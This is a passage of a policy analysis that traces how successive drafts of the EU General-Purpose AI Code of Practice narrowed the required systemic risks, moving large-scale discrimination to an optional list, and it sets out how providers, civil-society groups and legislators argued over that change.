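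Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired that group, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and has warned publicly about loss of control over AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs say they come from industry, academia and policymaking, and that the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for gender and geographic diversity. These criteria do not include a balance between specialists in fundamental rights and specialists in catastrophic hazards.

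Work on the Code began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024, according to IEU Monitoring (2024), and the chairs presented their first draft on 14 November. By then they had 427 submissions from a public consultation. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and sent 354 submissions. The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025, and participants sent another 336. The third draft followed on 11 March, and comments closed on 30 March.

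Around 1,000 participants, including representatives of member states, took part in the working groups and provider workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They did not all have the same access. Providers met the chairs in their own workshops, the first of which took place before there was any draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). In March 2025, the chairs were still planning to invite civil society organisations, and companies that build on other firms' models, to additional workshops.

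Providers therefore had an earlier opportunity to influence the text, but this does not show that they got discrimination taken off the required list. The chairs explained their changes in notes beside each draft. In some notes they said that providers had objected, for example to paperwork or outside assessment, but in the note on the shorter risk list they named no group that had asked for the change.

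### November 2024: six required risks

Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would treat six risks as systemic:

- cyber offence;
- CBRN weapons;
- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research, which could speed up AI development unpredictably;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and election interference;
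- large-scale discrimination.

The chairs did not rank these risks. But a provider had to determine which risks were "particularly relevant" to its model, so it might have argued for a lighter assessment of some. The discrimination entry covered only illegal discrimination. The dialect fault would count if it broke the law, as it might if most speakers belonged to one ethnic group, but not if it was merely unfair.

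Beyond the six, providers "may identify further systemic risks", such as major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance. Assessing privacy risks was therefore voluntary from the start. The chairs had not decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII), and asked participants for advice. They also asked which risks to add to the main list, but the list became shorter in each of the next two drafts.

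In November the chairs described the nature of systemic risks in neutral terms. A risk could be gradual or sudden, visible or hidden, intentional or unintentional. It could also combine low impact with high probability, which fits a single poor answer to a dialect speaker.

### December 2024: discrimination stays on the required list

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had five required risks instead of six because the chairs had merged automated AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". Large-scale illegal discrimination remained on the required list.

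The chairs did narrow the entry to discrimination that results from a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, and they excluded intentional misuse. The entry would still cover a model that rated some groups of job applicants lower without anybody intending this, but not a landlord's use of a model to write adverts that shut out an ethnic group. In the chairs' own examples, which resemble the dialect fault, a model might discriminate against large numbers of people through automated decisions about important matters, or pass its discriminatory patterns on to many products.

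The second draft also introduced a separate list of "additional risks for consideration". It included privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, along with large-scale harm to democratic processes, the environment and economic stability. The draft was inconsistent about whether providers had to consider the list. One passage committed them to considering it when they looked for further systemic risks, while another only "invited" them to draw on it.

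Discrimination was still on the required list in December and was demoted in March. Later accounts disagree about which draft demoted it, perhaps partly because the new list mentions "harm caused by model malfunction or bias". That phrase is an example of a problem with infrastructure and system reliability, but a reader could easily conclude from it that discrimination had already moved to the new list.

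Its survival in December is weak evidence that the chairs had decided to keep it. They had only three weeks between the comment deadline and the new draft, and they warned that they might not yet have dealt with passages left unchanged. In a separate note, the AI Office raised the possibility of moving the lists from the Code to its guidelines. It reasoned that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code.

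The chairs also published the considerations they had used to choose the required risks. Several concern damage that arrives quickly, spreads from one system to another, is hard to reverse, or comes from a few people or events. These fit catastrophes better than everyday harms, and discrimination has few of these features. Other considerations were practical, such as whether major international frameworks recognise a risk, whether a provider can assess it, and whether somebody has already shown how. Discrimination meets these much better, because researchers have tested language models for bias for years.

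### March 2025: four required risks

In the third draft, the chairs cut the required list to cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that the final Code of July 2025 specifies. They moved "risk to non-discrimination" to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which also included risks to freedom of expression and privacy.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
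|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required |
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required, with a new definition |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required, with a narrower definition | For potential consideration |
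| Privacy | Example of a further risk | Additional risk | For potential consideration |
| CSAM and NCII | Open question | Additional risk | For potential consideration |

A week later the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the required list included neither discrimination nor privacy. That is correct, but only discrimination had been removed from the list, since privacy had not been on it in any of the three drafts.

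Harm to democracy also moved to the optional list, though less visibly, because manipulation stayed on the required list with a changed definition. In November the entry included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". In December it still named election interference and the distortion of public discourse. The March entry covered the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially in long exchanges with a model, where this is likely to cause significant large-scale harm. Its examples were the manipulation of powerful decision-makers, large-scale fraud and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics. It mentioned neither elections nor democratic values. The chairs put risks to democratic processes and risks from false content on the list for potential consideration.

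The March definition of required risks could still cover a model persuading voters one by one in personal conversations, but it would be much harder to apply to a model filling the internet with false articles about a candidate. The chairs thus kept the part of the harm that a provider can test by observing its model in conversation, and moved the part that depends on what happens to public debate to the optional list.

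The chairs briefly explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but better addressed by the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

### How optional the second list was

Read literally, the third draft made the list for potential consideration only partly optional. Providers "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk that is specific to their model's high-impact capabilities and that they can reasonably foresee the model posing. This is stricter on privacy than the first draft, under which a provider "may" identify further risks. For discrimination, it replaces a firm requirement with one that depends on the provider's own judgement.

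The dialect fault would probably have failed the second condition because less advanced models are also biased, so a provider could have left it out. A provider would have to select the risk if it could show that only its most capable model discriminated in a certain way, for example by inferring a user's ethnic origin from subtle clues. But it would probably discover such discrimination only if it had already looked for it.

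The chairs' explanations suggested that addressing additional risks was voluntary. They wrote that the Code could accommodate additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". They also kept the considerations that suit catastrophes, such as speed and irreversibility, as a guide for selecting other risks. They removed the practical considerations, under which discrimination had been a strong candidate, explaining that these could change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances. A provider could select a risk that lacked some of the listed features, but the list gave it little reason to add discrimination.

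The third draft still listed "discriminatory bias" among the model propensities that can be sources of systemic risk, and providers had to consult this list when they described how a selected risk might arise. They might therefore have had to examine whether bias made their model more likely to manipulate certain groups. The exercise would not cover unequal treatment that led to none of the four required risks.

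### What each list required of a provider

Providers had specific work to do for each risk on the required list, starting with risk tiers. The first draft required them to sort dangerous capabilities, propensities (including bias) and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, including one that would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs admitted that they did not yet know what the tiers should be. The second draft required separate tiers for each identified risk, at least one of them unacceptable, so a provider would have had to state what level of discrimination it would not accept.

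The second draft allowed providers to define these tiers by the expected scale and type of use as well as by capability. For instance, a provider could have accepted a certain gap between dialects in a recipe app but ruled out the same gap in a hiring tool. The requirement also applied to any further risk a provider identified. This gave companies a reason not to assess privacy, because doing so would have required them to define an unacceptable level of privacy harm.

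In March the chairs made tiers compulsory only for the four required risks, because participants had told them that tiers might not suit the others. For the required risks, the third draft also asked providers to make their best efforts to find quantitative indicators of how close a model was to each tier. A provider that chose to assess discrimination would still have to set criteria for whether the risk was acceptable and describe at least one scenario in which the harm could occur, but it would not need a measurable threshold. This removed one obstacle to assessing discrimination voluntarily.

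The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release but did not specify when this was appropriate. In December the chairs limited outside assessment to cases where the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A model that was no more biased than its competitors might therefore have needed no outside assessment for discrimination, even though discrimination was on the required list.

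Under the third draft, from March, independent assessors would examine every risk that a provider had selected from either list, starting on 2 November 2025. The draft exempted models similar to ones already assessed as safe, and providers that searched for a qualified assessor and found none. A provider that selected discrimination would thus have faced more outside scrutiny of that risk than under the December draft. But it could avoid this scrutiny by not selecting discrimination, which the December draft did not allow.

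Even in December, discrimination had a weaker position than the other required risks in the rules on serious incidents. The second draft kept the AI Act's full definition of a serious incident, but providers committed to concentrating their search on incidents that were "more feasible to identify": deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. Breaches of fundamental-rights obligations were the only category in the definition missing from this list. The multitask model predicts this shift towards measurable harms, but here the drafters wrote it into the rules.

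All three drafts also required providers to write a report on each model that included the results of their risk assessment. In March the chairs added that the provider must explain how it had selected its risks, including its efforts to find any beyond the required four. A provider that left out discrimination would have to explain its selection to the AI Office, which could question the decision. The public might not see the explanation, because the third draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks. The second draft had required providers to publish their reports with sensitive passages removed.

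## The dispute over the third draft

The chairs had defended the shorter list by arguing that systemic risks must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws and the AI Act's rules for systems could deal with rights harms better. They also wanted the Code to build on safety practices that large providers already had. Critics, who had 19 days to comment on the draft, disputed all three reasons.

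### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

The chairs appear to have read the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65) strictly, as excluding harms that weaker models cause just as easily. On that reading, bias against dialect speakers would not normally count as a systemic risk.

In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025), which appears in the German parliament's lobby register, a group of model providers had already asked the chairs to take large-scale discrimination off the required list. They argued that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities and that it is hard to measure in the model alone because it depends heavily on how companies deploy the model. By the providers' account, the chairs had raised the possibility of removing it as an open question on the feedback form for the second draft. It is unclear whether the chairs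 would have removed it without the providers' encouragement.

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Meyer (2025) published the letter in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. Seven of the eight were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups. The other, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states in the negotiations while Spain held the Council presidency. They told her that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement they had reached, and urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

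The negotiators argued that deciding which models fall under the duty is separate from deciding which risks their providers must assess. A model comes under the duty because of its capabilities or reach. Its provider must then assess whatever systemic risks the model poses, and the Act names fundamental rights among the things at stake. The negotiators thought the drafters had used the test for choosing models to choose risks as well. Comparing the Act with the Digital Services Act, the negotiators argued that once a model is under the duty, its risks need no further test of severity or significance.

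The negotiators quoted the part of the definition that lists fundamental rights, but not the part that mentions high-impact capabilities. This seriously weakens their argument, because the capability condition is in the definition of systemic risk as well as in the rules for classifying models. If a provider had to assess every rights harm that its model might cause, the opening words of Article 3(65) would have no effect, and lawyers generally avoid readings that make part of a law redundant.

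The negotiators' account of what they intended deserves some weight, since they came from both institutions that adopted the Act. But they gave it a year after Parliament had approved the Act, and a court would start from the text. They also cited EU case law under which the legislature must settle the essential rules on a subject itself rather than delegate them. That argument would be stronger if the code could change the law, but it could not.

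The strict reading fits poorly with the rest of the definition, which allows for risks that matter because of a model's reach. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) illustrates this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. According to its maker, R1 was trained with too little computing power to fall under the duty automatically, but the Commission could still designate it because of how many people and businesses use it. Researchers and regulators had already raised concerns about its handling of personal data, bias and disinformation. Yet under the third draft, DeepSeek could have signed the Code without addressing most of these concerns.

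They slightly overstate how free DeepSeek would have been, because the draft still required providers to select other foreseeable risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Their example is a stronger objection to the strict reading of the Act itself. Suppose the Commission designates a widely used model that is somewhat less capable than the best. Its provider would take on the full duty, but hardly any of the model's harms would count, because hardly any are specific to frontier capabilities. Designating a model for its reach would then achieve very little, which is presumably not what legislators intended.

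CDT also cited the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, which cover fundamental rights. The Commission may write its own rules if a technical standard does not sufficiently address fundamental-rights concerns, so CDT found it odd that a code could neglect them. These provisions make it hard to argue that legislators thought rights irrelevant to general-purpose models. However, they do not establish which rights harms are systemic, because the Act can require a provider to report a harm after it happens without requiring the provider to look for it beforehand.

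Legislators took Recital 110, which mentions bias and privacy, almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary international code for developers of advanced AI, according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues. One of them helped write the Act as a European Parliament adviser. Under the Hiroshima Code, developers should attend to discrimination and privacy, and under Article 56 of the AI Act, drafters must take international approaches into account. These facts strengthen the case that legislators wanted rights included. They also help explain why the recital fits the definition so badly, since the recital's list was written for another document.

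The chairs' own list does not easily pass the strict test either, because weaker models can also help to write malicious code or persuasive messages. Microsoft (2025), in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also asked for harmful manipulation to come off the required list. It argued, in almost the same words the joint provider paper had used about discrimination, that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities, depends on deployment and is hard to measure in a model. If "specific to" means "found only in", Microsoft has a point, and parts of cyber offence might have to come off the list too.

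A looser test would be whether a risk grows substantially as models become more capable. That would be a good reason to keep cyber offence, but whether to keep discrimination would depend on evidence. CDT pointed to research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English and examined what the models inferred about the speakers, including their character, employability and criminality. According to CDT, the research found that larger models can be better at understanding African American English yet more prejudiced against it.

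This result counts against the expectation that the dialect fault will disappear as models improve. A provider might see its model's comprehension scores rise and wrongly conclude that speakers of the dialect now get equal treatment. The prejudice grows with scale but also appears in smaller models, so the study supports CDT on the looser test but not on the strict one. The study dates from early 2024, and providers have since released several generations of models and changed how they train them. A provider would have to test its current model to find out whether the pattern still holds.

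Neither side's reading fits every word of the definition. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticises its unclear and redundant terms, such as "high-impact" beside "significant impact", and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. The looser test is probably the best available, because it gives effect to the opening words without making the references to reach and fundamental rights meaningless. Under it, a provider could leave out a bias that is no worse in its model than in older ones. The provider would have to check that this was true, but the third draft did not clearly oblige it to do so.

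### Whether other laws would cover the gap

The chairs' second reason has merit beyond its convenience for model providers. The dialect fault does far more damage in a hiring tool than in a recipe app, and the company that makes the product knows what it is for. Microsoft argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025) that model assessments should work alongside the product assessments that the high-risk rules already require. Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models and often disagrees with the largest developers, raised a similar concern in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft. It warned that examining a model without its context could be the wrong way to handle well-evidenced risks.

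CDT replied by going through each law the chairs had named. The AI Act's own rules for systems may not cover a product at all. Suppose a company builds a general writing assistant on the model with the dialect fault. People may use it for job applications and letters to landlords, but the Act does not require its maker to look for bias unless the product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

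A hiring tool does fall into one of those categories, so its maker must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. The maker can test the tool on different dialects, correct for the differences it finds or choose another model, so CDT goes too far in concluding that a risk coming from the underlying model would escape the rule. But the maker usually cannot retrain the model, so it may have to limit the effects in one product while the same fault persists in hundreds of others. The Act's rule on checking training data for bias does not help much either, since CDT reads it as covering the model's data only if one company provides both the model and the tool.

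The Act also requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. This obligation covers public authorities and private organisations that provide certain services, but CDT estimates that it leaves out the vast majority of private organisations. A public employment office would have to assess the hiring tool's effects on applicants' rights, while an ordinary private company hiring its own staff generally would not.

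Events after March 2025 weakened this part of the chairs' argument. The chairs relied on high-risk rules that were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026, one year after the duty on model providers. The 2026 Omnibus delayed those rules and the impact assessment for such tools until December 2027. The chairs could not have known this, but under the arrangement they described, the hiring tool maker's obligations now start more than two years after the model provider's.

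A company building on a model also needs to know about the model's faults. The third draft required providers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but did not require them to share this documentation with companies using the model. CDT doubted that a general promise to share whatever those companies needed would change much. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, makes a related complaint that only public authorities would see certain evaluations and the measures taken to deal with personal data.

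Providers wanted to share even less. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, they argued that discrimination depends on deployment, but they also suggested replacing a description of all their tests and results with a general statement about testing. Their worries about trade secrets were understandable, but companies further along the value chain need more information about the model to deal with discrimination, and the providers were proposing to shift that work to them without supplying the information.

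Data-protection law is a better substitute for the privacy part of the duty than for the discrimination part. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires companies to limit the personal data they use and to assess risky processing. CDT objected that regulators were still working out how the GDPR applies to AI models. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out when a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the law, but it left the decision to case-by-case assessment and did not prescribe particular safeguards.

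CDT wanted the Code to turn that opinion into common practice. The chairs could reasonably answer that data-protection authorities should clarify the law if it is uncertain, and that these authorities already had some power to act. CDT's Brussels-based counterpart, CDT Europe (2024), had noted that some regulators had found violations in the use of data scraped from the web. Several authorities were also investigating DeepSeek by March 2025. But those investigations came after the model's release, whereas an assessment under Article 55 could identify a problem beforehand.

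The two platform laws fill less of the gap. Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act cover a model only if its provider runs a very large platform or search engine and uses the model there. CDT also cited an early analysis which found that platforms, in their first assessments, focused more on what users post than on the design of their services, including their algorithms. Bias in a model is much closer to a design problem.

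The Digital Markets Act is the weakest item on the chairs' list. It is a competition law for the largest digital companies, which it calls gatekeepers, and some model providers are not gatekeepers. CDT points out that it contains no assessment of fundamental rights. A gatekeeper might have to comply with it when building AI into one of its main services, but the law gives nobody a reason to check whether a model treats dialect speakers fairly.

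The chairs' second reason fails almost completely for some harms, because only the model's provider can act where they begin. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of child sexual abuse material in training data, which can enable a model to produce more of it. Outside researchers found such images in LAION-5B, a large set of training images, but only because the dataset was open. Most training data is not open, so a company that licenses the finished model cannot check or clean the data.

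Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI's effects on society, compared a general-purpose model to a car engine. She argued that regulators set safety standards for engines instead of certifying each vehicle built with one. Regulators in fact approve both whole vehicles and their parts, which makes the comparison more useful. An engine maker would still be expected to test its engines even if the car maker will run tests later. Similarly, for the dialect fault, the model's provider would measure the gap between groups and share the results, and the maker of the hiring tool would decide whether the gap is acceptable in hiring. Other laws could then support the provider's work without replacing it.

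### Building on companies' own frameworks

By early 2025, many large developers had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches them. In a note with the draft, the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of framework many companies already used. Sixteen organisations and individuals responded in a joint letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

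The signatories reviewed the frameworks the chairs had cited, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. They concluded that only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta and Google had left bias and discrimination out of theirs. The companies had written these documents voluntarily and chosen which subjects to cover. If the drafters treated those subjects as the natural content of a legal duty, the companies would in effect have chosen what the law required of them.

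Hugging Face had anticipated this in December 2024. It noted that the first draft's categories closely matched the frameworks of several large developers. It found this understandable, since drafters looking for agreement would start with what companies were willing to do, but it thought people outside the industry would have to work harder to get their concerns recognised. It also objected that a few companies had defined and measured these risks themselves, with little outside scrutiny and often on the basis of elaborate scenarios.

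The drafters' approach did have an advantage, though. Companies' frameworks covered different risks, so a common list would require most companies to address some they had left out, even if every item on it came from an existing framework. Persuasion and cyberattacks, for example, each appeared in some frameworks but not others. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given after the final Code appeared, Campos (2025) describes companies as "cherry picking" their risks. Campos, who founded SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' frameworks, thought that no developer except perhaps Google DeepMind had covered all the usual risks.

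This is a good answer to the complaint that the Code only copied what companies already did, but it does not answer the complaint that companies' choices had set the limits of the list. Although combining nine frameworks fills the gaps in each one, it cannot add a harm that nearly all of them leave out.

People knew how to test for discrimination, so a lack of methods does not explain why it was missing. *Civil society's urgent warning* cited a list of hazards for general-purpose models, published by the engineering consortium MLCommons, as evidence that companies can identify such harms in practice. A company with no bias thresholds in its safety framework could still have run bias tests and reported the results in the same document as its results on weapons.

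Marcus gave the most balanced assessment of this approach. She saw considerable value in turning scattered commitments into a shared standard. But because the draft relied largely on existing practices and earlier voluntary promises, she expected it to do more to ease companies' compliance than to improve safety. She hoped regular updates would strengthen the standard.

The AI Act does not make industry practice the limit of the duty, so the third reason is more political than legal. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, went further, telling the AI Office that treating fundamental rights as optional contradicted Article 56(4), which asks the Office to aim for codes that take account of everyone affected. That provision is probably too general to settle which risks belong on a list.

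The political reason still mattered, because a voluntary code needs companies to sign it. If the large providers had refused to sign a broader Code, the AI Office would have had to examine each company's own way of complying, and the public might have had less protection from every risk. The joint letter's signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to cut the Code down to win signatures, and insisted that there had to be a limit. Nobody could know in March 2025 how many companies would have refused over discrimination alone. The providers who wanted discrimination removed had used the phrase "red line" only for the demand to give outside evaluators deep access to their models.

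### Who wanted which risks on the list

The positions people took in the dispute did not divide neatly between rights groups worried about present harms and safety groups worried about catastrophe. Some people responded to different drafts, so the table shows which draft each was responding to.

| Who | Draft | Wanted on the required list | Wanted off it, or lower down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT Europe | First | Broader discrimination, privacy, mass surveillance, CSAM and NCII | Less well-evidenced risks, lower down |
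| Group of model providers | Second | None named | Large-scale discrimination |
| Hugging Face | Third | Cyber offence | CBRN, manipulation and loss of control |
| Signatories of the joint letter | Third | Fundamental rights, CSAM and NCII | None named |
| Microsoft | Third | None named | Manipulation |

CDT Europe took the strongest position against putting catastrophic hazards first. It called the first draft's priorities "backwards" because cyber offence and CBRN headed the list while discrimination came last. It saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much danger in those areas compared with other technology, but a lot of evidence of bias. It wanted the chairs either to state that the order had no significance or to list the risks with the strongest evidence first.

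It also proposed widening the definition of discrimination to cover bias in any decision with serious consequences for a person. It argued that "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect small minorities, and that "illegal" would tie them to laws whose application to AI was uncertain. Under the proposed wording, the dialect fault would count in a hiring tool even if no law protected speakers of the dialect, but probably not in a recipe app.

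Yet CDT Europe did not want every societal harm on the list. It called disinformation's effect on trust in the media a vague risk without clear evidence of severe harm. It also warned that broad definitions could threaten free expression, since political campaigns try to persuade people and legitimate biology can resemble weapons research. Three months later, the negotiators complained that providers would no longer have to assess the spread of disinformation. So people who agreed that the duty should cover fundamental rights still disagreed about which harms were definite enough to regulate.

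By March, CDT was asking for rights to be treated the same way as catastrophic hazards. It praised the rules on unacceptable risk levels and independent assessment, but regretted that discrimination could fall outside both. It also noted that the draft did not require outside assessors to question a provider's choice of risks.

Other groups concentrated on who made that choice. WITNESS, which works on video and human rights, argued that providers should not be the only ones to decide which systemic risks they assess. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC also wanted changes to the list of risks, but it thanked the chairs for their openness and accepted that there was limited room for substantial changes by then.

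Two signatories of *Civil society's urgent warning*, The Future Society and Pour Demain, are think tanks that work on risks from advanced AI. They signed alongside the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe. The letter objects to the treatment of fundamental rights and sexual images, but does not propose removing weapons or loss of control from the required list of risks. At least some safety organisations therefore supported a broader list. Their signatures do not fully show their priorities, since each signatory also made its own detailed arguments about the Code.

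Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, signed the letter. This does not show that they favoured the optional list, because organisations decline to sign joint letters for many reasons, including lack of time. Campos later called the Code a major success and welcomed a set of risks that every company has to cover. That is an argument for a required list, and it would apply equally to one that included discrimination.

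Safety specialists were also among the drafters. Campos names Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute from its early days; Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-founded it; and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research organisation. Other safety organisations still criticised the draft for being too narrow.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also had mixed views of the draft. It signed the joint letter, and Marcus regretted that the chairs had narrowed the range of risks and diluted the safeguards since the first draft. But she called the third draft "significant progress" in governing AI and welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to avoid independent assessment.

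Hugging Face came closest to reversing the chairs' list. In December it had found cyber offence and large-scale discrimination better grounded than the other four risks, though it had doubts about how to measure either in a model. In March it accepted cyber offence as a required risk but objected to requiring CBRN, manipulation and loss of control. It argued that when a risk lacked an agreed scientific basis, smaller developers could not show they had done enough about it, whereas large companies could produce tests that looked relevant. It suggested moving those three risks to the optional list, at least until the next review in two years.

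Hugging Face had an interest in lighter rules for open and smaller developers, but its point about evidence was reasonable at the time. It quoted a study that found no immediate risk from the biological knowledge of the models then available, and it compared loss of control to science fiction. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the study is a poor guide to which risks belong on the list today. The study also called for more work on how future models might increase biological risk, which is a reason to keep testing for it.

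Even where Hugging Face and Microsoft wanted the same change, they had different reasons. Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that more advanced models play a major part in misinformation on platforms, and it did not trust developers to define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. Microsoft argued that manipulation arises mostly in finished products and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques there. According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), Microsoft sent its paper to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April, more than a week after comments on the draft had closed. Companies could therefore lobby a national government as well as the chairs.

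Nearly everyone argued that resources were scarce. CDT Europe did not want providers to spend limited capacity on unproven weapons risks at the expense of bias, Hugging Face feared that better-evidenced risks would get too few resources, and Microsoft wanted to spare "finite risk management resources" from requirements without clear value. Because the same argument supported three different sets of priorities, choosing between them requires evidence about the harms themselves. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve European digital industry associations found the third draft encouraging but complained more generally that it still required too much reporting.

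Several critics suspected that lobbying explained the shorter list. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues took the change as a sign that the process was giving way to corporate interests. They reported that a participant at a workshop on 24 March had spoken of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Meyer of pressure from the United States. He thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

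The providers got the change they wanted on discrimination, but not on outside assessment. They had asked for outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only where a model added risk and the company lacked the expertise to assess it. The third draft made it the norm, and Microsoft was still objecting in April. If the chairs had simply been giving way to companies, they would probably have given way on this too, since outside assessment would have cost the companies more than a bias assessment. A mixture of persuasion, legal caution and concern about signatures is a more plausible explanation than pressure alone.

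The negotiators met AI Office staff on the day they sent their letter, and Benifei thought afterward that there was room for improvement. The Commission did not take a position before it had the final text. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, acknowledged the letter's strong words about the scope of the law and its suggestions for better wording. She promised to talk to everyone involved while the chairs wrote the final version.

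## How the final Code treats the two kinds of harm

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), keeps the third draft's four required risks. It replaces that draft's list of risks for potential consideration with a procedure that every signatory has to follow to find other systemic risks. A provider can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it has to consider discrimination first.

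### Two routes to a full assessment

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always assess the four specified systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must assess any other risk only if its own selection process identifies that risk.

The provider starts by listing potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It works from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, democratic processes and the environment. The provider must also consider serious incidents, experience with similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. For instance, if the AI Office published a warning about dialect bias, signatories would have to consider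 it when they next compiled their lists.

The provider then analyses the characteristics and possible sources of each listed risk and decides which risks are systemic. Only those go on to the full assessment.

Summaries of the Code sometimes leave this route out. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, a law firm's briefing, presents the four specified risks as the final version's "identified systemic risks", but the Code uses that term for any risk the provider arrives at by either route. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote that only four risks required compulsory assessment under the third draft. That remains true of the final Code in the narrow sense that only these four go through the full assessment whatever the provider thinks of them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accurately describes four fixed risks and a further duty to look for others. Gil Gasiola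 (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, calls the four "default systemic risks", a good name because it does not imply that the list is complete.

The Code mentions CSAM and NCII only in Appendix 1.1, as examples of risks from illegal and harmful content, and not among the specified risks. *Civil society's urgent warning* objected in March to leaving them to voluntary measures, and the final text only partly meets that objection. A provider must draw on these examples when it compiles its list of risks, but it can then decide that neither is systemic for its model. It could argue that weaker models cause the same harm, because image models well behind the frontier already produce sexualised fakes, as Hacker and colleagues point out.

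### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the specified risk that comes closest to a societal harm. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Unlike the March definition, the final one mentions democratic processes, which manipulative capabilities could undermine along with fundamental rights.

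A party that used a model to hold a tailored conversation with each of a million voters could clearly fall under this definition. A model that gave voters the wrong polling date by mistake would not, because nobody would be trying to distort anything. The dialect fault would also fall outside it. Hacker and colleagues find almost no reference to fundamental rights in the other specified risks, and they consider the reference in this one very limited.

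The harmful manipulation category shows that a procedure suited to catastrophic hazards can be applied to a societal harm, provided the harm can be expressed as a measurable capability. A provider could measure how often its model changes test participants' minds and set a risk tier at the level of a skilled human persuader. The result would be of little use for predicting the effect on an election, which also depends on who uses the model, how many voters they reach and what those voters hear from everyone else. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, the Commission's taskforce of signatories was still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios.

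### Where discrimination can drop out

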